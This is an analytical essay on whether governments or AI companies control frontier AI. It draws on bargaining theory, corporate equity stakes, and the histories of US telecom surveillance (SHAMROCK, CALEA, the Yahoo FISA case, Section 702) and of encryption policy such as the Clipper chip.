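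In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret. According to Isaacson, the military worked out the terms of service. He also reports that SpaceX sold or licensed a military version, Starshield, to the American government, which could decide how to use it. Until then SpaceX had been partly a donor, and the Pentagon had few contractual rights over what it did. The new arrangements gave the American government some of Musk's discretion. Ukraine gained much less, and now depended on an American company and its contract with the American government.

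### Power held by permission

People who think governments decide can reply that Musk had this power only because Washington let him have it, and that a power isn't real if somebody else can take it away. They can say the same of AI developers, which operate under laws that a legislature could change.

The argument would also imply that parliament sets interest rates, because it could repeal the statute under which the central bank sets them. Nobody concludes that. The bank's wishes affect rates every month, while parliament's affect them only if it steps in or if the bank adjusts its decisions to stop it from stepping in. A developer is in much the same position, and it makes the decision itself when it chooses between two features that no official has thought about.

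Governments can also find it hard to withdraw permission. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them and moved to rescind them. Chesterman treats this as a sign of how contingent state power is, though a defender of governments could call it a simple change of policy. Reis suggests that governments hold back because they compete with one another, which gives each an incentive not to hamper companies that add to its national power. Developers benefit from this rivalry even without lobbying.

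With an open-weight model, a government can't take its permission back after the release, because nobody can recall the copies.

Most governments never gave permission, because neither the developer nor its data centres are on their territory. They can ban a model, but they can't make a foreign company supply one. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. The United States has legal power over its developers that these states lack, so the claim that companies act only by permission is far more convincing for the United States than for a small country that gets its AI from abroad.

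## The view that governments and companies depend on each other, and the public limits both

A developer with a half-built data centre needs officials to approve its power line, and an intelligence agency that wants the best model needs the developer to supply it, so both lose if they fall out. Some writers on AI policy therefore argue that governments and companies mostly strengthen each other rather than compete for power. Others think any contest between them matters less than the workers, users, courts and voters who limit what both can do.

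### What each side gets from the other

*The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), by two former White House officials, describes what American companies and their government could trade. Companies need electricity, foreign researchers and protection from spies. Anthropic estimates that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The government needs the companies to explain the technology and help build it into military and intelligence work. Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, and Collins thought such strong partnerships were still rare in late 2025, so the paper is partly a proposal.

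Companies probably need the state most for security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that labs could use their own money to reach level three of the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale in about a year, and level four in two or three years. Reaching level five generally takes years of investment and a partnership with government.

Singh and Reuel sort these relations into four kinds, depending on whether a state strengthens or weakens a company, or a company strengthens or weakens a state. Their example of a company strengthening a state is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models follow the censorship rules and serve the security services. They add that help can turn into dependence if a government adopts a company's surveillance tools and later can't manage without them. They have no measure of power, though, so their scheme can't show which side gained more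 from an exchange.

Staff also move between governments and companies. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying, and that a former NSA director joined OpenAI's board. Foreign governments notice such ties, and sometimes assume they exist. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system as an extension of American state power.

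Government contracts are a small part of the exchange. The Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million each, far less than the biggest technology companies' capital spending. Tax breaks are larger. *AI First* (Climate and Community Institute, 2026), a critical report on federal AI policy, calculates that the government let three companies avoid $50 billion in taxes in 2025. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that a data centre's returns depend less on tax incentives than on how soon it gets power. An official who can speed up or delay a grid connection may therefore have more leverage than one who offers a tax break.

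### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is a gradual increase in government control, short of a seizure. The Cairo Review forecasts this increase and says it has already started in the United States. *Soft Nationalization*, an online discussion of the idea, distinguishes owning frontier AI from controlling it, and suggests that the US government probably wants only certain kinds of control. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts subsidies, export controls and equity stakes as nationalisation too. That seems too broad, since a government can subsidise wheat without nationalising farming.

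Government equity stakes in AI companies are the most literal form of this mutual dependence. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about one such stake. Asked around the start of October about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The US government already holds a stake in the chip maker Intel, and India may take a small one in Sarvam AI, a developer that received public support.

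A company might give away shares to protect itself. Kalash calls a small public stake "political insurance", which could cost less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. Sebastian Mallaby gives a more commercial reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. He thinks investors would see a stake as a sign that the government is on Altman's side and will make sure OpenAI gets contracts.

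A government that owns shares in a company may be slower to investigate it. Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund, with limited or no voting rights and no promise of a rescue. Such a stake would earn the government money and tie it to the company, but it wouldn't change who controls the model or decides how it is deployed.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more formal partnership, in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together. Access to scarce chips would be the main reason to join. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate and more secure than one run by large companies or a single state.

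However, calling a deal a "partnership" reveals little about its terms. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares Nvidia, the chip maker that offers countries partnerships to build their own AI, with the American oil company in Saudi Arabia that renamed itself the Arabian American Oil Company. Both used the language of partnership to present a sale or a concession as a shared national project.

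### The obsolescing bargain

Oil and mining also gave rise to the best-known theory of how such deals change over time. Raymond Vernon set it out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains the steps. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so a government that wants the mine offers generous terms. Once the company has paid for the mine, it can't move it. Meanwhile, local firms learn the business, so the government needs the foreign company less. The government can then raise taxes, add conditions or seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date.

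When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built up allies in Chile and abroad, and it got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing.

The theory explained manufacturing less well. Factories are usually smaller and easier to move than mines, and their know-how is harder to copy. A company that keeps bringing in new technology also gives the government a reason to keep to the deal. The Mexican government's bargaining position was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and it weakened once those companies had close ties with local suppliers and customers.

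A government can put pressure on an AI developer through its physical assets, but if it seized a model and lost the people who built it, it would soon own an outdated one. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard compares the leading labs to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines, which a government can use as leverage much as it could a mine. Their models, however, lose value extremely fast. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the rate at 3.2 log points a year, so a model version loses about 96% of its value in twelve months.

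The same speed makes delay expensive for the company. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), notes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A developer is therefore most vulnerable after it has paid for a model but before it has released it. At that point, a government can press for concessions just by delaying the release.

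A government's position with an AI company depends on whether it can give up the company's service. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) finds that public bodies need their own experts and suitable contract terms to assess a service and stop using it. Britain depends on American developers much more than they depend on Britain. It has plenty of expertise but no frontier developer. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Britain can't guarantee its access to American models, and it lost access to two of them in June 2026, along with everyone else.

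### A worked bargain

The mathematician John Nash published a model in 1950 that shows how alternatives affect a deal. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2024), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, apply it to governments and multinational companies. Each side has a fallback, which is what it is left with if they reach no agreement. Let V be the value of the deal, s the state's fallback and f the firm's. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If money can move freely between them, each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left:

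State's share = s + (V − s − f) / 2

Firm's share = f + (V − s − f) / 2

Suppose a contract for an AI model is worth 100 to the two sides together. The state could get 60 by making do with an older system, and the firm could get 20 by selling its computing time to others. Agreement therefore creates an extra 20, which they divide equally, so the state gets 70 and the firm 30. (All the numbers are invented.)

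| Situation | State's fallback | Firm's fallback | Gain from agreeing | State gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat and no close rival | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| The state threatens the firm | 60 | −10 | 50 | 85 | 15 |
| Threat and rival suppliers | 90 | −10 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Rival suppliers but no threat | 90 | 20 | −10 | No deal | No deal |

If the state threatens a penalty that would leave the firm at minus 10 without a deal, the state gets 85 and the firm gets 15, and the state never has to carry out the threat. If rival suppliers then raise what the state could get without a deal to 90, the state gets the whole 100. The firm still signs, because zero is better than minus 10. Without the threat, the firm would refuse the deal and keep its 20, and the state would buy from a rival.

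In this model, a threat and a rival supplier are equally useful to the government, because a change of 30 in either side's fallback moves the split by 15. But a threat can also weaken the government's own position. If banning the firm would disrupt the government's work and lower its fallback from 60 to 40, the government would get 75 instead of 85, only 5 more than with no threat.

Companies can also make the state's fallback worse, and Bhaumik and colleagues interpret some corporate political activity as an attempt to do this. If a developer became so hard to replace that the state's fallback dropped from 60 to 30, the state's share of the original split would fall from 70 to 55, and the developer's would rise from 30 to 45. Company engineers who work inside an agency may have this effect whether or not their employer intends it.

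Among other things, the model leaves out that a firm may value a principle more than the contract. If breaking its own rules were as bad for the firm as losing 60, the deal would be worth only 40 to the two sides together. That is less than the 50 their fallbacks add up to even under the threat, so the firm would refuse and take the penalty. Some firms may not put any price on a principle, and then the arithmetic doesn't apply. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about whether the company's limits on use were up for negotiation.

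The model also assumes that the two sides can divide the gains in any proportion. They can divide money that way, but a usage policy either allows a use or forbids it. The model further assumes that both sides will keep their word. Patell and Guest, who study promises between states, point out that a promise may not survive a shift in power or a change in the people who made it. An AI developer has the same worry about a government that may have new leaders or a better alternative next year. The model also has only two parties, so it leaves out the public.

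### The public as a limit on both

People who stress the role of the public argue that workers, users, courts and voters deter companies and governments from some choices, and that the two then bargain over the rest. They don't usually claim that the public itself chooses how AI is used.

This can happen when talent is scarce. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study in which 70% of the top AI researchers based in the United States between 2010 and 2021 came from abroad. Many of them could presumably leave for another company or another country. In the first row of the table, agreement creates a gain of only 20. If the contract would drive away researchers worth more than that to the firm, no split could leave both sides better off. With the threat, the gain is 50, so the loss from resignations would have to exceed 50 to prevent the deal.

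Governments face the same limit. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised Chinese lab could fall behind if its best researchers left, even with privileged access to state computing power. Researchers' ability to leave also gives employee protests leverage, but less so if equally good researchers are willing to take the jobs. The employees who have this leverage are a small, well-paid group whose opinions may differ from those of most voters.

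Reputation affects many more people. Kalash thinks the largest AI companies face a crisis of legitimacy over jobs, surveillance, copyright and energy use. Users can switch to a competitor, and business customers may drop a supplier that embarrasses them. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), how much customers care about safety may depend on what the company sells. A bank that builds a model into its payment system will probably ask more questions about safety than someone who uses a free chatbot.

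Elections can change what a government wants from a bargain. Bhaumik and colleagues describe a government's aims with a simple formula:

U = aW + (1 − a)B

W is the total welfare of the citizens, B is the private benefit to the political elite, and a is the weight given to the citizens' welfare, from 0 in a perfect autocracy to 1 in a perfect democracy. The paper cites studies that found a higher weight in the United States than in China or Turkey, and a higher weight in Turkey during its democratic years than under dictatorship. It also notes that some autocrats care about their people and that democracies also serve their elites.

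In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Mallaby says that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. Trump seems aware of the public's mood. Hale (2026) reports in *'It would make 'em rich'* that in June 2026 Trump presented government stakes in AI companies as a way for Americans to share in the profits, and said they would like AI better if they did. Public opinion at least affected how he argued for the idea, though it is harder to tell whether it affected what he wanted to do. People who use American models in other countries have no vote on the matter.

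Courts belong on this list because outsiders can start a case. Singh and Reuel mention the copyright suit against OpenAI as an example of how states weaken companies, but a newspaper, *The New York Times*, brought the suit. Anyone using a framework that includes only states and companies has to attribute a third party's actions to one of them. Eden and colleagues give outsiders a larger role, arguing that democratic governments have to consider consumers, labour groups and campaigners, so a company must bargain for favourable policies even when officials are friendly.

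The main weakness of this view is that the public's limits may leave a lot undecided. If the public would tolerate both a cautious release and a reckless one, someone else chooses between them. Companies and governments can also try to change what the public will tolerate, and a promise to share AI profits with citizens may be one such attempt.

### Six questions on which the views part

People who think governments decide, people who think companies decide, and people who stress mutual dependence or the public give different answers to six questions:

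1. Can a government compel an unwilling company? If companies can win in court or bear the penalty, a government's legal powers exaggerate its influence.
2. Can a government replace a company that refuses? If a rival quickly supplies the same thing, the refusal costs the company a customer and changes little about how AI is used.
3. Who controls the release of a frontier model? The developer normally sets the date and the list of customers, so the evidence to look for is a release that went differently because officials, a cloud provider or the public wanted it to.
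4. Who writes the rules? A law may do little to restrain developers if they drafted it or were already doing what it requires.
5. Does public pressure last? A company may drop a project after a protest and take up a similar one when people have stopped paying attention.
6. Does the answer vary between countries? A government with frontier developers on its territory has options that Britain lacks, and one that faces no contested elections has less to fear from its public.

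## Whether governments can compel companies: telephone and internet surveillance

American intelligence agencies have relied on telegraph, telephone and internet companies since the Second World War. Leaks, lawsuits and a Senate investigation have exposed many of the secret arrangements, including what officials asked for and how companies responded. This history provides a much longer record of government compulsion than the few AI disputes so far.

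### Project SHAMROCK, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the US military access to every international message. In August 1945 the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' telegrams, so it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for copies. This became Project SHAMROCK. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, thought it was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

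The Army had no legal order to show the companies. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice-president of Western Union then agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The Army went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president gave in, provided that the attorney general found the programme lawful. RCA's president also wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

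The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Federal law forbade carriers to divulge messages, and the executives feared the communications workers' union, which had often reported them for minor breaches of the rules. All three companies were handing over messages by early October, although the committee found no proof that the attorney general ever gave the assurance they wanted.

In 1947 the companies also asked for an assurance from the president. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, said he was speaking for the president and promised ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. His office tried to get Congress to change the law in 1948, then dropped the amendment because it did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The next defence secretary repeated the assurance in 1949. Nobody the committee interviewed knew of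 a later one, so the programme apparently ran for another 26 years with no assurance beyond these conversations.

The companies and the National Security Agency (NSA), which took over the programme in 1952, denied that any company received money or favours. According to the hearing record of the Church Committee (1975), the companies chose at the outset to keep no documents, and understood that the government would use only foreign targets' messages, but never checked whether this was so. From about 1964, RCA's magnetic tapes let the NSA sort telegrams by computer and pick out those of Americans on its watch lists, who included protesters. By the 1970s, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

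Western Union International stopped taking part in 1972, after company officials discovered the copying. The committee mentions no penalty, so the other companies could perhaps have stopped too. The defence secretary ended the programme in May 1975. The NSA said he did so because it had become less useful and the risk of exposure had grown. The committee found that the agency had never obtained a warrant and had apparently violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

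### CALEA and the cost of building access

SHAMROCK required companies only to share what they already had, but the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required them to design their networks to allow wiretapping, which the FBI feared digital switches and mobile phones would make impossible. A carrier must be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them, along with the numbers dialled, when officials present a court order or other lawful authority.

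Officials may not dictate how carriers design their systems or veto a new service. Carriers need not decrypt a message if only the customer has the key. Congress exempted "information services", which included email. It authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995, but carriers generally had to pay to adapt anything newer themselves. A court could fine them up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

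The carriers argued about costs and technical standards, and got the deadlines postponed, but they built the systems. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, extended the act to broadband providers and some internet telephone services. Universities and others challenged the extension in court and lost. Congress can evidently make an industry build what the government wants, though in this case it had to pass a law, contribute public money and wait several years.

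### The secret programme after September 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect some Americans' international calls and emails, and records of many more, without orders from the FISA court. As in 1945, the agency began by asking companies to cooperate. *Working Thread, NSA IG Report*, notes by the blogger emptywheel on a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, describes the agency's first letters, which told companies that the president had authorised the request under the Constitution and that the attorney general agreed it was legal. One company began supplying the content of emails in October 2001, a second in early 2002 and a third in April 2005, while a fourth supplied a limited amount for some months in 2003.

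AT&T was an especially willing partner of the NSA. *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T's 'Extreme Willingness to Help'* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues) describes a partnership that went back decades. AT&T installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs, and the NSA's 2013 budget for the partnership was more than twice its budget for any similar partnership, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) reports. It is unclear how much of that money went to AT&T. DW's *AT&T 'key partner in NSA spying'* (2015) quotes an NSA reminder to be courteous when visiting AT&T sites, because "This is a partnership, not a contractual relationship".

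AT&T replied that it does not "voluntarily provide information", according to PBS's *How AT&T Helped the NSA Spy on Millions*. A court order covered some of its help, including the wiretapping of the United Nations headquarters, but a company can insist on a court order and still be eager to help.

Qwest, then the main local telephone company in 14 western states, turned the NSA down. Its chief executive at the time, Joseph Nacchio, later said through his lawyer that the agency had no warrant and did not want to seek one. He also claimed that the NSA had first approached him in February 2001, before the attacks, and that the government punished Qwest for refusing by withholding contracts. These claims are hard to assess because Nacchio made them while defending himself against insider trading charges, and secret contracts would have helped explain his optimism about Qwest's revenue when he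 sold his shares. The jury that convicted him in 2007 did not hear this account. Qwest was also in serious financial trouble by 2002, which could be enough to explain why it lost government business.

No court ordered Qwest to comply. To get such an order, the government would have had to defend the programme before a judge, which it was trying to avoid. Qwest's refusal probably gave its own customers' records some protection, but the NSA still had records from AT&T and other companies.

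Customers of the cooperating companies could seek a remedy only in court. In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed *Hepting v. AT&T* on their behalf. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about equipment that copied internet traffic into a locked room in San Francisco. The government argued that the case would expose state secrets, but the judge let it go ahead in July 2006. AT&T then faced potentially enormous damages.

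In July 2008 Congress removed that risk. Under the FISA Amendments Act, a judge had to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that officials had asked for the company's help in writing and told it that the president had authorised the activity and that it was considered lawful. The NSA's letters of 2001 seem to have met almost exactly this test. The judge dismissed *Hepting* in 2009, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

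Supporters of the immunity argued that it would be unfair to ruin companies for trusting the government in an emergency, and that without it companies would hesitate to help next time. Opponents said that it rewarded companies for breaking the law and kept the courts from deciding whether the programme was legal. Both sides may be right. The immunity also gave companies a reason to expect forgiveness if they agree to a legally doubtful request in future.

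### Yahoo's secret case

The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government order companies to help monitor people it believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each one. Yahoo refused to comply with the orders it received, arguing that they violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. In November 2007 the government asked the FISA court to compel it. The court ruled against Yahoo on 25 April 2008 and refused to suspend its order during the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

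On 9 May the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt. It wanted a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Yost (2014), in *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply*. For a company of Yahoo's size that was affordable at first, but ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* adds that the daily fine would have doubled every week. After n weeks, the total in millions of dollars would have been

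F = 1.75 × (2ⁿ − 1)

At that rate, the fine would have reached about $26 million after four weeks. The appeals court ruled on 22 August, 15 weeks after the government's request, by which time the fine would have reached about $57 billion. Microsoft had offered less than $45 billion for all of Yahoo that February. The court might never have let the fine grow that large, but Yahoo could not count on that. Yahoo filed a compliance report on 14 May, three months before it lost the appeal.

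Yahoo did win on one issue. The government had argued that the company had no right to bring its complaint, but the appeals court held that Yahoo could rely on its customers' rights, according to a summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That office says Congress wrote many of the safeguards the judges had relied on into the 2008 law, and added others. In the short run, though, the ruling mostly helped the government. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that officials showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply.

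### PRISM, the Snowden disclosures and the 2015 reform

The public learned of all this from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who gave secret documents to journalists in 2013. One was a court order that made Verizon, a telephone company, hand over its customers' call records every day. Others described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from nine internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple.

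The internet companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers and said they supplied data only when the law required it. PRISM ran on orders under Section 702, the part of the 2008 law that replaced the Protect America Act. The government had to compensate companies at the going rate for the assistance it compelled. The telephone companies had resisted even less. A FISA court judge noted in August 2013 that no company had ever challenged an order for bulk call records.

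Publicity changed the companies' behaviour. Yahoo asked the FISA court to unseal its case eight days after the first disclosures about PRISM, and several of its competitors demanded the right to publish how many orders they received. Companies also encrypted more customer data.

In May 2015, in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of call records. A month later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and required the NSA to obtain narrower orders for them. The act also provided for outside lawyers to argue against the government in the FISA court, a change Yahoo welcomed when it published the last of its court papers in 2016.

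The FISA court had approved the bulk programme many times and Congress had renewed the law behind it in 2011, so it would probably have continued if Snowden, a contractor, had not disclosed it. He, a few journalists and a civil liberties group seem to have had more effect on it than any telephone company. They had much less effect on Section 702, which the 2015 act left largely unchanged.

### Section 702 in late 2026

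Section 702 lets officials order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The FISA court approves the rules once a year but not the individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Many targets write to or call people in the United States, so the agencies also collect Americans' messages, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

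The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). But Congress could not agree on the privacy rules. It passed two short extensions in April 2026, the second for 45 days (The Washington Times, 2026), and then let the law lapse on 12 June.

Companies still have to comply. The FISA court had approved another year of surveillance in March, and that approval is valid until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force, that companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the court can still hold a company in contempt. It cites a 2008 ruling against Yahoo that such orders can remain in force after the law behind them ends.

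Some lawmakers worry that a company will go to court anyway and stop supplying data while the case is pending. McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expect such a challenge to fail.

In November, intelligence officials and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. More than 25 civil society groups want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages, and oppose attaching an extension to the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled either question by 18 November. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the law, says he has never felt so close to real reform. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, so public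 and congressional pressure may already have affected how the agencies use what they collect.

In June two Republican committee chairmen wrote that, if necessary, the administration should draft an executive order authorising the surveillance that the lapse would end. Companies would then have to decide, as in 2001, whether the president's authorisation was enough, and they would be much less certain of protection from lawsuits.

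### Why most companies complied

Secrecy made it easier for companies to agree to surveillance. The telegraph executives feared their employees' union, and customers who don't know about surveillance can't complain or switch companies. But secrecy also kept companies from getting credit for resisting. For five years Yahoo could not tell its users that it had fought the government, so when PRISM became public it looked like another willing participant.

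Companies also wanted legal protection. They asked for it in 1945, 1947 and 1949, and Congress granted it retroactively in 2008. The telegraph companies sometimes accepted weak protection, ignoring their own lawyers and relying on promises that Forrestal himself said might not last. Section 702 protects companies that comply from their customers' lawsuits, while those that refuse risk contempt of court, so companies have very little to gain by refusing.

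The small number of companies also helped the government. In 1945 the Army needed only three, and could use Western Union's agreement to put pressure on ITT. But when there are few suppliers, each may have something that nobody else can provide. The director of national intelligence told the court in 2008 that Yahoo alone had access to the messages he wanted. The government could manage without Qwest, but it could not get Yahoo users' emails as easily from anyone else, so it went to court.

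This record may make companies look more obedient than they were, because it comes from leaks and investigations, which mostly concern programmes that went ahead. If a company quietly refused and the agency gave up, there may be no document recording it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with telephone and internet companies works best for data. AI developers store their users' conversations and uploaded files, and a developer ordered by a court to hand these over is in nearly the same position as Yahoo. The order can be secret, the developer can comply easily, and the user may never find out. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so officials would not have many to persuade.

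Compulsion works less well when the government wants the model itself. Carriers needed licences and already had a regulator that could set technical rules for them, whereas an American developer needs no licence to release a model. A telegram also exists whether or not the company wants to help, and a courier can copy it overnight, but a model for military or intelligence work needs engineers to adapt it, fix security holes and replace it when it falls behind. A court could see whether Yahoo's data had arrived, but would find it much harder to tell whether a developer's engineers were doing their best. Taking a copy of the weights would make the government less dependent on those engineers, but only until the model went out of date.

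CALEA is a closer precedent, because it required carriers to build wiretapping systems and keep them working. Engineers can test whether a switch delivers the right calls, and they could test whether a developer had removed a particular filter from a model. A general duty to supply the best possible model would be much harder to enforce. A developer raising a free-speech objection to a retraining order would also be asserting its own rights, while Yahoo's objection rested on its customers' rights.

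Finally, a few people in each telegraph company could keep SHAMROCK going, and most of them didn't know what the NSA did with the messages. Retraining a frontier model would take a team of specialists who understood what they were changing, and any of them could object, resign or talk to a journalist.

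## When companies resisted and won: encryption

The 1994 wiretapping law required telephone companies to build in access for the police, but it let them carry messages they could not decrypt. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) point out in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that, according to the legislative history, a carrier may even offer encryption for which it keeps no key. A company could therefore put its customers' messages beyond the government's reach by giving up its own ability to read them. American officials tried to prevent this for much of the 1990s and failed. Their failure and Apple's two later disputes over encryption are the strongest evidence against the view that governments decide when they choose to.

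### Keys and who holds them

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. When people store photos in an ordinary cloud account, the company usually holds the key, so it can view the photos and give them to police who have a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices hold the keys. If a court orders the company to hand over their messages, it can provide only scrambled text.

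Until the 1970s, governments had a near monopoly on strong encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that gives each person two linked keys, a public one that anybody can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. Two strangers could now write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret.

Key escrow is an attempted compromise in which users get strong encryption, but a third party keeps a spare copy of each key and releases it when the police have legal authority. Diffie objected that this brought back the need to trust an outsider, which his method had removed. A store of spare keys is also an obvious target for spies and thieves.

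### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones that encrypted calls with a strong, secret algorithm from the NSA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury would each keep half of each chip's key. Nobody had to use the chip, but officials planned to buy so many phones with it that the rest of the market would follow. AT&T agreed to build a Clipper phone.

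Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association, whose members included AT&T, which also supported the plan. More than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates asked the administration to drop the chip, and over 50,000 people signed an online petition, a very large number at the time. The standards institute invited comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. The administration still made the chip a federal standard in February 1994. A month later, a poll found that 80% of Americans opposed it. In June, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T's laboratories, published a flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while shutting out the police.

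Kehl and her co-authors call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow". Jarvis and Martin disagree in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. They interviewed 11 people who had been close to the dispute, and none thought the flaw was decisive. The administration also kept promoting key escrow until 1997, in versions that let private companies hold the keys. Both accounts may be right, since the flaw could have ended the chip but not the policy behind it.

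In October 1996 Vice-President Al Gore offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption for two years if they promised to build products with "key recovery", the new name for escrow. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, and the alliance eventually had more than fifty members. It is unclear how many intended to build such products. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSA was a member, attacked the policy in *The New York Times* less than a year later.

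Most of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed thought the decisive argument was about foreign sales. Microsoft and its allies said that customers abroad would not trust a product if the US government could get the key to it. In 1997 the European Commission rejected escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, which strengthened the argument. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, recalled that "nobody looked too closely" at whether the argument was true. He also thought privacy groups would have been far less formidable without Silicon Valley. The interviewees were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, and some had reputations to defend, but former officials and former opponents mostly agree that industry was important. The one clear dissenter, a former NSA technical director, credited court rulings and public anger over privacy.

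People who think governments decide can answer that no company disobeyed an order, because Clipper was voluntary. According to EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, FBI documents show that the bureau thought this type of encryption had to be compulsory, but Congress never passed such a law. The companies therefore defeated a proposal, which is easier than defying a court, as Yahoo tried to do. But officials held back largely because they feared for an industry that was driving economic growth, and Baker says they accepted its forecast without checking it. That looks a lot like structural power, although Microsoft also lobbied hard, so it is difficult to separate the effect of structural power from that of lobbying.

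### Encryption export rules

The government's other lever was export control. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and officials refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has

N = 2ⁿ

possible values. A 40-bit key therefore has about 1.1 trillion, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key, the standard for online commerce by 1999, has nearly 5 sextillion (5 × 10²¹) times as many again. Many companies could not afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one to Americans too, although no law required it.

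These rules became harder to defend as foreign products spread. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products that were, on average, about as good as American ones. One institute projected that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a range so wide that the estimate was mostly a guess. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, eventually sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. Some officials also favored exports for security reasons. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that it was better for foreigners to buy American encryption than Israeli or Russian products "that we didn't know anything about".

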